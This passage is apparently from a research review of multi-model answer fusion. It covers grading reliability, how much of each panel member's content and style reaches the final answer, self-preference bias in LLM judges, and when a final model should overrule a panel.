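Suppose this happens to 2% of unmet criteria. With three answers for each of the 933 criteria in the bottom row, about 55 would move up. Without them, Standard Council's rate for single-source points would be about 59% instead of 51%. An error rate of 6 or 7% would close the gap with the 85.7% for points that two members made.

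Random errors of that size seem unlikely if DRACO grading is as repeatable as grading on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of software tasks. When one model graded the same SWE Atlas answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Three different graders agreed less well, with kappa values of 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that is consistently too lenient on some criterion causes less trouble here, because it would usually credit both the panel's answer and the final answer.

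Other evidence on graders is mixed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that, for exam answers graded with a rubric, small graders at low effort account for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. DRACO seems harder to grade, since Zhong and colleagues found that its scores vary widely between graders. Wu and colleagues also replaced DRACO's met-or-unmet verdicts with five levels. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found that a model's marks for short answers matched experts' well on a two-level scale, but less well as the scale became finer.

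Wu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade 30 of the questions. Its average scores put the systems in a similar order, but it graded only the two fused versions, Grok and Claude. Without its marks for GPT and Gemini, there is no second check on how many panel members made each point, so the coverage table rests on DeepSeek's marks alone. Counting only a mark of 4 as met changes the single-source rate to 54.9% but leaves the overall pattern the same. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but grading errors probably don't explain all of it.

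### Two answers traced through the pipeline

Because Standard Council saves the analyst's notes, Wu and colleagues could follow individual points from the panel to the final answer. They describe two cases. DRACO-056 asks for an analysis of New Zealand's structural-steel market, and DRACO-048 concerns insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. The table gives the grader's marks out of 4.

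| Question | Criterion | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Employment figures | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Steel | Opening year of a stadium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steel | Tariff structure | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Steel | Method for estimating missing data | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurance | Anonymised claim cases | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Insurance | Whether the budget is enough | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
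| Insurance | Ranking of providers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the steel case, each of the four criteria was met by exactly one panel member, and all four points reached the final answer. GPT's answer contained yearly employment figures. Claude's answer included a caution that an official series for steel tonnage was missing, along with indirect ways to estimate it. Grok's notes combined GPT's estimate with Claude's caution about method in an instruction to present GPT's table "as a triangulation range, not official", and the final answer includes that warning next to the figures. The final answer scored 88.1, above GPT's 81.7, Claude's 67.6 and Gemini's 58.9.

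The insurance answer scored 57.4, just below the lowest panel answer at 57.5 and well below Claude's 65.8. GPT and Gemini had both ranked the providers well enough to meet the criterion. Grok's notes ruled out ranking the insurers Hiscox or Chubb as "best" without comparing their policy wording, and the final answer gave conditional buying advice instead. Gemini and Claude had also said clearly whether €15,000 would be enough. The final answer was so uncertain about the budget that its mark on that point fell to 1.

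The final answer can weaken or drop a point even when most of the panel made it. Here, Grok did this to two points that two of the three models had made. Despite the score, this may not have made the answer worse for a real user. None of the models could read the insurance policies, and a ranking based on memory could have misled someone about to buy one.

All three panel answers met the remaining insurance criterion, which was about anonymised claim cases. Grok's notes listed the information to request, and Grok copied that list almost word for word into the final answer. The grader gave the final answer only 2 on this criterion because it didn't present the list as case studies to obtain from insurers under a confidentiality agreement. The coverage table counts this among the 14 lost points that all three panel members had made, although much of the relevant text is still in the final answer.

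Grok's caution in these cases may have come from its prompt, so it can't be attributed to the model itself. Wu and colleagues had instructed it to separate supported claims from disputed or unverified ones and to explain why it excluded unsupported claims. A model that is usually less cautious might have responded to those instructions in the same way. Testing whether Grok is more cautious than other models would require another final model with the same prompt, while testing whether the prompt caused the caution would require Grok with a prompt that asked for firm recommendations.

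Other designers give even stricter instructions. The prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tells the final model to add no new substantive content, and to omit a claim or mark it as uncertain if the panel's answers disagree and give no way to settle the matter. In such a pipeline, the designer decides in advance that the final model may omit unresolved claims.

### Shared wording in Mixture-of-Agents

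Wang and colleagues studied the same issue by comparing the wording of each panel answer with that of the final answer. They used BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share, here three to five words long. For each question, they then checked whether the panel answers that shared more wording with the final answer were also the ones their GPT-4-based evaluator preferred.

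The final answer tended to resemble the better input answers more closely, but only slightly. The rank correlation between an input answer's quality and its similarity to the final answer was positive but no higher than about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely. Two other measures of text similarity also gave positive correlations. This suggests that final models draw somewhat more on better answers, though a good final model might also produce similar wording without copying it.

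Each panel member's average overlap with the final text shows one exception to this preference for quality. In the three-layer pipeline, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote last, and its own panel answers had the highest overlap, at 0.51. WizardLM, which had a higher solo win rate, followed at 0.45. The other models ranged from 0.40 down to 0.36, in the same order as their solo win rates where Wang and colleagues list them. Qwen may have favoured its own facts or may simply have phrased the same facts the same way twice, and BLEU can't distinguish between these explanations.

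In one of their examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth", and Qwen's final answer combined points from three models. Qwen's panel answer described the song's mix of rock, pop and Latin music, Llama 3 identified it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas of Matchbox Twenty and Carlos Santana, and WizardLM said that it spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evaluator's preference was 0.35 for Qwen's panel answer and 0.99 for both WizardLM's answer and the final one.

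## Whose style does the final answer carry?

A synthesized answer probably reads mostly like the work of its final model, but no published study appears to have measured style directly by changing the final model while keeping the panel fixed. Indirect evidence comes from authorship research, which shows that models have recognisable styles and that rewriting a text hides much of the original author's style. Answer lengths suggest that the panel and the instructions also affect style.

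Under synthesis, the final model's habits can show up in any sentence, except where it copies the panel's phrases or layout. Under selection, the style is entirely the chosen panel member's, though style may influence the choice.

Different parts of a style can come from different models. To attribute wording and tone, a researcher can compare the phrases in a fused answer with those each model uses when it answers alone. Counts of headings, lists and words allow the same comparison for layout and length. These comparisons only work if the instructions match, but even matching instructions can limit them. Wu and colleagues told both the panel and the writer to begin with a short executive summary and use clear sections, so the presence of those features in a Standard Council answer is weak evidence of which model they came from.

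Hedging is harder to attribute because a qualification is also part of the content. In the steel answer, the warning about the employment figures drew on Claude's caution about method, and the refusal to rank insurers came from Grok's notes. Counting hedging words would not distinguish the two, so attribution requires checking whether any panel answer made the same qualification.

### How recognisable is a model's style?

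Classifiers can identify the source of an unfused answer very reliably. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then removed parts of the text and trained new classifiers on what was left.

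| What the classifier received | Correct source (%) |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1 |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Layout only, with the text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

Word choice provides most of the information that identifies which model wrote an answer, and layout alone provides a good deal. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

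Format instructions didn't remove these differences. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. A fusion prompt that prescribes length and layout would therefore probably leave the final model's word choice recognisable.

Newer models can recognise styles without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and op-eds without giving them a list of candidates. The three best models named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their explanations, they associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and a charitable treatment of opposing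 views, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés.

Recognition was much worse for the other eight companies, at 35% or less. The same three models attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. If a fused answer reads like Claude, the final model could therefore be Kimi K3. Even the best of the five named the exact model for only 10.7% of texts, so this method can't reliably tell apart two final models from the same company.

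### What happens to a style after another model rewrites the text?

A rewrite removes many of the features that identify the original author, but it leaves others that a classifier can learn to use. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers from their five models, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. The classifiers identified the original model 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. Because GPT-4o mini rewrote all the answers, the differences the classifiers detected had to come from the originals.

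Sun and colleagues conclude that part of each model's signature lies in the meaning of its answers. That is likely, but a paraphrase can also preserve the order of the points and the space given to each, so structure may account for some of the signal that remains after paraphrasing.

Accuracy falls much further when the classifier was not trained on rewritten text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on financial-risk passages from seven models. It identified the source of 98.7% of the original passages, but only 53.1% after another model paraphrased them and 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of company filings. Guessing would give about 14%. Classifiers whose training included the same kinds of rewriting scored between 99.3% and 99.8%.

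Once this difference in training is taken into account, the two studies agree that the original author's usual phrases mostly disappear while subtler traces remain. In a fusion pipeline, a panel member's choice and order of points might likewise survive even when the final model has replaced the phrasing. But each rewriter in these experiments worked from one text at a time. A final model that merges several answers can reorganise them more freely and could leave less of any one author's pattern.

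Neither study tested whether the rewritten text resembled the rewriter's own writing. An ordinary authorship classifier wouldn't settle this for fused answers, because it could attribute them to the wrong model with high confidence. Armstrong allowed one classifier to give no attribution when it was uncertain, but after the rewrite into company-filing style, it still gave a single, incorrect attribution for 41% of passages.

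The closest work is on texts with one human and one AI author. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had the ideas for a text and who wrote its prose. For texts with human ideas and AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 99.3% of the time and the source of the prose 81.2% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because human writing that a model had only lightly edited counted as AI prose. A reader can thus sometimes recognise one author's ideas in another's wording. This may be harder when both authors are language models, which Desai and colleagues didn't test.

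In MoA, the final text overlaps heavily with the panel answer from Qwen, which is also the final model. This fits the expectation that the final model supplies the wording, though Qwen may have copied from its panel answer. Wang and colleagues also found more overlap with every panel member in the three-layer pipeline (0.36 to 0.51) than in the two-layer one (0.31 to 0.40). They suggest that the answers may become more alike with each layer. If so, some of the panel's stylistic differences disappear before the final model writes its answer.

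### Longer answers than the final model writes alone

In Wu and colleagues' study, Grok wrote much longer answers as the final model than it did alone. Its solo answers averaged 2,277 words, while the fused answers averaged 4,101 in the one-call version and 4,746 in Standard Council. Claude's solo answers, which were also part of the panel's input, averaged 5,333 words.

Wu and colleagues don't give average lengths for GPT and Gemini, but their token counts allow a rough estimate. The analyst's notes averaged 7,150 words and made up most of the 14,144 tokens the writer received, which implies about 1.9 tokens per word. At that rate, the three panel answers totaled about 11,500 words, or 3,800 to 3,900 each. The one-call answers were therefore slightly longer than the average panel answer, and the Standard Council answers were longer still.

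The fused answers were closer in length to the panel's answers than to Grok's solo answers. Part of the reason may be that they covered more points, which usually takes more words. The instructions may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues told the panel to aim for "thorough coverage rather than brevity" and asked the writer for a comprehensive answer. For its solo answers, Grok received a separate instruction that the paper's appendix doesn't reproduce. If that instruction emphasized thoroughness less, some of the difference in length came from the prompt. The study also kept short or unhelpful answers, which could have lowered the average length of Grok's solo answers.

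MoA's answers also tended to be wordy. Wang and colleagues tested it on FLASK, a benchmark that scores answers on 12 skills. MoA did better than Qwen alone on robustness, correctness and insightfulness, but it was weak on conciseness, and they describe its answers as moderately more verbose. MoA's prompt asks for a comprehensive reply, so here too the instruction may be partly responsible.

### What the length correction suggests about MoA

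Wang and colleagues don't report answer lengths for their different final models, but the AlpacaEval scores provide indirect evidence of length because the benchmark's grader tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues correct for this preference with a logistic regression that predicts the grader's choice from the models being compared, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long.

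Correcting for answer length raised MoA's win rate from 59.8% to 65.1% with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the final model, but lowered it from 78.7% to 65.7% with GPT-4o. Judging by these scores, Qwen's fused answers were probably shorter than GPT-4's reference answers, and GPT-4o's were probably longer. If so, most of GPT-4o's 18.9-point lead over Qwen before the correction came from its longer answers.

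The same comparison is possible for four small models that took turns as the final model in a three-layer pipeline. The table shows how many percentage points the correction raised or lowered each win rate. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat and GPT-4o worked with the usual six-model panel, while the small models worked with a panel of the same four.

| Final model | Correction when alone | Correction when writing last |
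|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | +10.1 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o | +6.2 | −13.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +12.3 | +7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −9.3 |

All six corrections are lower in the right-hand column, which suggests that every model wrote longer answers when merging than when working alone. The models also stay in the same order within each group, so those that seem to have written relatively long answers alone also seem to have done so as the final model. Length would then depend on both the final model's tendencies and the material or instructions it received.

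However, the corrections depend on both length and how strongly the grader rewarded extra words from each model. GPT-4o's correction changed by 19 points and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's by 5, but GPT-4o didn't necessarily add four times as many words.

### A direct test of style

The simplest direct test would give two final models the same prompt and one panel's saved answers to a few hundred questions. The models would come from different companies, and neither would have been on the panel, so neither would read its own draft. Each would also answer the questions alone, with the same instructions on length, layout and caution.

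For any feature that can be counted, such as words, headings or hedges per thousand words, a researcher could then calculate

s = (fused − panel) ÷ (solo − panel)

Here "fused" is the feature's average in the fused answers, "panel" its average in the panel answers, and "solo" its average when the final model answers alone. A value of 1 means the fused answers match the final model's solo average, and 0 means they match the panel's average. The measure is useful only when the panel and solo averages clearly differ.

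The estimates above give a value between −0.1 and −0.2 for length in Wu and colleagues' one-call version. The fused answers were slightly further from Grok's own length than the panel's answers were, but this is an imperfect test because the instructions differed.

Measuring word choice requires classifiers trained on some fused answers and tested on answers to other questions. One classifier would try to tell which of the two final models wrote a text when the panel was fixed, and another would try to tell which of two panels supplied the material when the final model was fixed. Both might score close to 100%, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers still identified the original author 91% of the time after a paraphrase. If they did, accuracy alone couldn't show whether swapping the final model or the panel changed the wording more, and the researcher would also need to compare how much each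 swap shifted the frequency of individual words and phrases.

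## Does the final model favour answers that resemble its own?

Language models that act as judges often prefer their own answers, but most of that preference disappears once researchers control for answer quality and for how well the judge can assess the question. Some models still show a smaller preference on some tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from judges that score answers or choose between them, so it applies most directly to selection. It applies to synthesis only if the final model weighs the panel's answers in a similar way.

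A final model could favour answers like its own for three reasons. It might recognise a text as its own, from a label or from the writing. It might rate a familiar style more highly without identifying the author. Or it might favour an answer because it would have reached the same conclusion. For example, if a final model would open a carbon-tax answer with economic efficiency and favours an answer that does the same, the reason may be the argument, whoever wrote it.

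Each cause needs a different remedy. Removing model names prevents only recognition by label. Rewriting every answer in one style makes the writing harder to recognise and reduces the advantage of familiar phrasing. Neither step changes the answers' conclusions, so a final model could still prefer the answers it agrees with.

### Early evidence from news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and chose the better one. In a separate prompt, it had to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 did so correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

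Each model also favoured its own summaries more than the other models did. Suppose model A prefers its own summaries to B's with probability p, and B prefers its own to A's with probability q. If both applied the same standard, p + q would equal 1, whichever model wrote better summaries. For every pair, the sum was above 1. This could happen without the models recognising their own writing, because a model that favours short summaries may write short ones and then prefer them.

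To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the trained models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. In another test, the researchers told the models who wrote each summary but swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of the two news collections, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. The researchers consider these results evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

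### When is a preference for one's own answer justified?

A judge that chooses its own answers more often than other models' answers may have written better ones. Suppose its answer was better on 80 of 100 questions and it chose its own answer 80 times. It may have judged every question correctly, or it may have chosen its own answer on 70 of the 80 questions where that answer was better and on 10 of the 20 where it was not.

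Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two kinds of error with a formula that amounts to

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better. The average probability that the judge votes for itself is u when its answer is worse and m when its answer is better. In the second version of the example, both terms equal 0.1 and the bias is zero, although the judge chose its own answer on half of the questions where that answer was worse. Unjustified self-preference therefore has to be measured by u.

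Calculating u requires an independent measure of quality. Mathematics and multiple-choice questions have correct answers that software can check. For open-ended writing, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold" judgements as a proxy for true quality and subtracts them from the scores a judge gives its own answers.

But u still overstates self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of any answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the better rival. They then calculated

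excess = probability of voting for its own inferior answer − probability of voting for the other model's inferior answer

They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The effect varied widely.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer (%) | Excess (percentage points) |
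|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple-choice questions | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat instructions | 39.1 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models, even though it could often recognise its own writing. This result is based on only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior.

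Agreement with an answer's conclusion doesn't seem to explain the remaining excess self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. Style or self-recognition could still be responsible. Having the judges reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and tended to increase it on the multiple-choice questions.

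The part that the control subtracts also matters for a fusion pipeline, because a wrong answer is just as bad for the user whether or not favouritism caused it. The figures for Llama 3.3 imply that it gave another model's wrong answer a probability of about 42% against a correct one. A final model that would have failed a question alone may also choose badly among the panel's answers to it.

Larger models sometimes showed a larger excess. On the multiple-choice questions, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 19.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. These are older models, so the trend may not apply to those fusion products use now.

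### Newer judges, with and without labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on a task that removes differences in writing style. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored every set from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen it. The sets still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

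Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

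With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, so the exclusion matters. A further analysis kept all ten judges and let the degree of self-preference vary by judge. It found no significant average effect, but large differences between judges. The average is therefore of limited reassurance for a fusion pipeline, which usually has only one final model that may not be typical.

Labels had a more consistent effect. Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had scored almost equally and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

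Results are more mixed when answers carry real model names. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored cybersecurity plans on which the researchers had swapped the models' names. ChatGPT raised its score by an average of 0.33 when a plan carried its own name, and Claude by 0.11. The average change across all four models was zero, so Gemini and Grok together must have lowered their scores for plans carrying their own names. A name's reputation can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, which made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini to do the reverse.

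A pipeline that labels the final model's own answer therefore adds a bias. Numbering the answers instead, as MoA does, would easily prevent it.

### Rewriting every solution in the same style

Researchers explain self-preference differently when answers are unlabelled. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that judges overrate text they would have been likely to write. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If familiar style is part of the cause, giving all answers the same style should change which ones a judge chooses.

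In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 220 competition mathematics problems with four small reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GLM-Z1-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B. They formed every possible panel of three. When a panel's models disagreed, the researchers kept one solution for each distinct answer, so that repetition gave no answer an advantage. Each panel member then chose one of the solutions or rejected them all.

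The judges evaluated the solutions once in their original form and once after Qwen3-8B had rewritten them as plain prose, under instructions to keep the length, reasoning, equations and final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the rewrite.

| Panel | Qwen judges | Phi judges | GLM judges | Nemotron judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Phi, GLM | 60.8 → 60.8 | 65.0 → 70.7 | 62.4 → 63.8 | not on panel |
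| Qwen, Phi, Nemotron | 62.1 → 63.9 | 68.2 → 70.6 | not on panel | 57.8 → 58.1 |
| Qwen, GLM, Nemotron | 55.7 → 54.8 | not on panel | 54.2 → 59.4 | 50.4 → 51.9 |
| Phi, GLM, Nemotron | not on panel | 65.2 → 64.2 | 65.1 → 67.9 | 63.7 → 60.9 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve settings, stayed level in one and fell in three, with an average gain of 1.4 percentage points across all twelve. Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. When Lee and colleagues repeated the same prompt on problems that had divided the panel, the judges changed 44.2% of their wrong choices and 11.7% of their correct ones.

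The larger gains suggest that style affects some judges' choices, but they don't establish self-preference. Headings and bold type could mislead Phi as much in GLM's solution as in Phi's own, and accuracy alone doesn't show whose solutions the judges chose. It would be evidence of self-preference if a judge often picked its own wrong solutions before the rewrite and did so less often afterwards.

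Rewriting also left many signs of authorship. A classifier that used only formatting identified which of three models had written a solution 94.1% of the time before the rewrite and 72.2% afterwards. With word counts, the figures were 94.6% and 88.5%. A judge that can recognise its own solutions might therefore still recognise them after the rewrite.

### Hiding names in only part of the pipeline

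Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested how model names affect the panel of three models in TRUST, a pipeline that evaluates political statements. The models act as a critical, a balanced and a charitable reader, and score each statement from −2 to +2 for its factual argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each model sees the other two models' names, scores and reasons, and can revise its own scores. A formula then takes the median, so TRUST has no final model in the sense used here.

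For each revision, Dietrich calculated

signal = (new score − old score) × sign(average of the other two old scores − own old score)

Dietrich ran 30 statements five times each through three single-model panels and one mixed panel. A positive signal means that the model moved towards the others. The effect of names is the average signal when names are visible minus the average when they are hidden.

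| Panel | Effect of names in the second round only | Effect of names throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all roles | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in all roles | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| GPT-5.2 in all roles | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One role for each model | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Hiding names in the second round made almost no difference. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash had also checked facts before the first round, and all three readers still saw its name. When Dietrich hid that name as well, the effects were larger. He attributes the near-zero results to opposing effects that cancel out. A simpler explanation is that the fact-checker's name was visible in both conditions of the first comparison, so it couldn't detect the name's influence.

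With names visible throughout, the single-model panels moved more towards their peers, while the mixed panel moved less. Dietrich concludes that mixed panels are more robust, but none of the effects was statistically significant. He twice ran the version with all names visible, and the Gemini panel's average signal was 0.407 the first time and 0.469 the second. That difference of 0.062 is larger than three of the four effects in the right-hand column, so even the direction of those three is uncertain.

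The mixed panel reached agreement after 61% of its second rounds, compared with 45% for Claude, 45% for GPT and 30% for Gemini. But the Claude panel was less influenced by its peers, with an average signal of 0.220 in the first set of runs with visible names, compared with 0.354 for the mixed panel. The results don't show models favouring their own name, because the extra effect came from hiding the fact-checker's name, which was Gemini's even when all three readers were Claude or GPT.

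### Karpathy's council

LLM Council hides the models' names during ranking. When Karpathy used it to discuss book chapters, he saw little sign that models preferred their own answers. VentureBeat quotes him as saying they were often "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". The models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and ranked Claude lowest.

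This makes extreme self-preference unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate amount. If four answers are equally good, an unbiased judge should put its own first 25% of the time. A judge that did so 50% of the time would be heavily biased but would still prefer another model's answer half the time. Karpathy's remark doesn't include the counts needed to distinguish these possibilities.

He also disagreed with the models' shared preference for GPT-5.1, finding its answers too wordy and preferring Gemini's more condensed ones. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that judges make correlated errors because they share preferences for length or style. Averaging their scores can then preserve or even amplify these errors. A council could therefore favour one kind of answer even if none of its members favours its own answers.

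### When the final model is also on the panel

In the default set-ups of LLM Council, MoA and Fusion, one of the panel answers that the final model reads is its own. The model may recognise that answer, and it can support the same conclusion twice, once as a panel member and again when it weighs the answers.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of this arrangement. Lee and colleagues used only judges that had contributed to the panel, so they had no outside judge for comparison.

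A direct test could use two models, A and B, and one saved answer from each to every question. A would merge the two answers in one run and B would merge the same two in another. The researcher would count how many of the points found only in A's answer, and only in B's, reached each final text. Then

self-preference = (A's points kept by A − B's points kept by A) − (A's points kept by B − B's points kept by B)

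with every term as a percentage. Suppose A keeps 60% of its own points and 40% of B's, while B keeps 55% of A's and 45% of its own. The result is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. If A's points are simply better, both models should keep more of them, and the subtraction removes that shared preference. Repeating the test after a third model has rewritten both answers would show how much of the remaining difference depends on style.

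A final model chosen from outside the panel, as in Hermes by default, never reads a draft of its own. But its draft is then missing as a source of facts, which could be a serious loss if it is one of the strongest models available. Self-fusion also avoids the problem, because one model wrote all the answers and the final model can't favour one over another based on who wrote it.

A final model from outside the panel may still favour answers from models similar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that behave like them, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* cites a finding that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated. If the reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output are correct, a Claude final model could favour answers from Moonshot's Kimi K3 even when Claude isn't on the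 panel.

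## When the final model and the panel disagree, which prevails?

Neither prevails consistently. A final model can correct a panel whose majority is wrong, and sometimes even one that is unanimously wrong. It can also give up a right answer because several panel members repeat the same wrong answer, or because a single member argues persuasively for a wrong answer. Researchers can count these cases when a question has a checkable answer. Most counts come from mathematics and multiple-choice tests, with open models much smaller than those in commercial fusion products.

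### Four possible outcomes

If the panel's answer is the one that most members gave, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | The final model follows a right panel | The final model spoils a right answer |
| Panel wrong | The final model corrects the panel | The final model follows a wrong panel |

The bottom-right cell also includes cases where the final model replaces one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

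Let a be the share of questions that the panel gets right, c the share of wrong panel answers that the final model corrects, and s the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Overruling the panel raises accuracy only if c ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the panel's accuracy, c is the share of the panel's wrong answers that the final model corrects, and s is the share of the panel's right answers that it replaces with wrong ones. If the panel is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times s. If the panel is right only 30% of the time, overruling it raises accuracy even when s is twice c.

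Results on the mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used show that a method can lose more right answers than it recovers. A majority vote was right 72.2% of the time, and at least one panel answer was right 83.6% of the time, so choosing better among the panel's answers could add at most 11.4 percentage points. Multi-Agent Verification, in which several models approve or reject each answer on criteria such as valid reasoning, recovered 40.0% of the right answers that the vote had missed but kept only 89.1% of those the vote had found. It therefore gained about 4.6 points and lost about 7.9. Lee and colleagues' own method recovered 53.6% and kept 98.4%, for a gain of about 6.1 points and a loss of about 1.2. Both methods use several judges instead of one final model, but the same calculation applies to a final model.

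When the majority is wrong, the panel often has no correct answer for the final model to select. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three models each answer 150 competition problems 16 times. When a model's majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared among its 16 answers 43% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' data, the share is about 41%.

On open questions, a final model can also avoid taking sides. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that a model optimized for coherence can describe an unresolved conflict in such abstract, softened language that the panel appears to agree. It proposes a check that publishes a synthesis only if its sources are verifiable, and otherwise reports the conflicting positions.

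### Correcting a wrong panel

In *Beyond Consensus*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) report that a final model can recover the right answer even when the panel unanimously gives a wrong one. Their method, trace-level synthesis, gives the final model each panel member's full reasoning, not just its conclusion. They found that helpful corrections consistently outweighed harmful ones, and they attribute the gain to correct intermediate steps that a vote would discard.

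Suppose three models count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. All three add 50 and 33 and answer 83. One of them notes in its working that 16 numbers are divisible by both, but does not subtract them. A vote returns 83, while a final model that reads the working can subtract the 16 and answer 67.

The claim about unanimous panels is strong because such panels are usually right. In Stan and Napoletano (2026), *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, unanimous councils of three models were wrong 18% of the time. At that error rate, the final model corrects more answers than it spoils only if its correction rate is more than 4.6 times its spoiling rate. Farmanfarmaian's results also suggest that some of the corrections could be solutions the final model reached without using the panel's answers.

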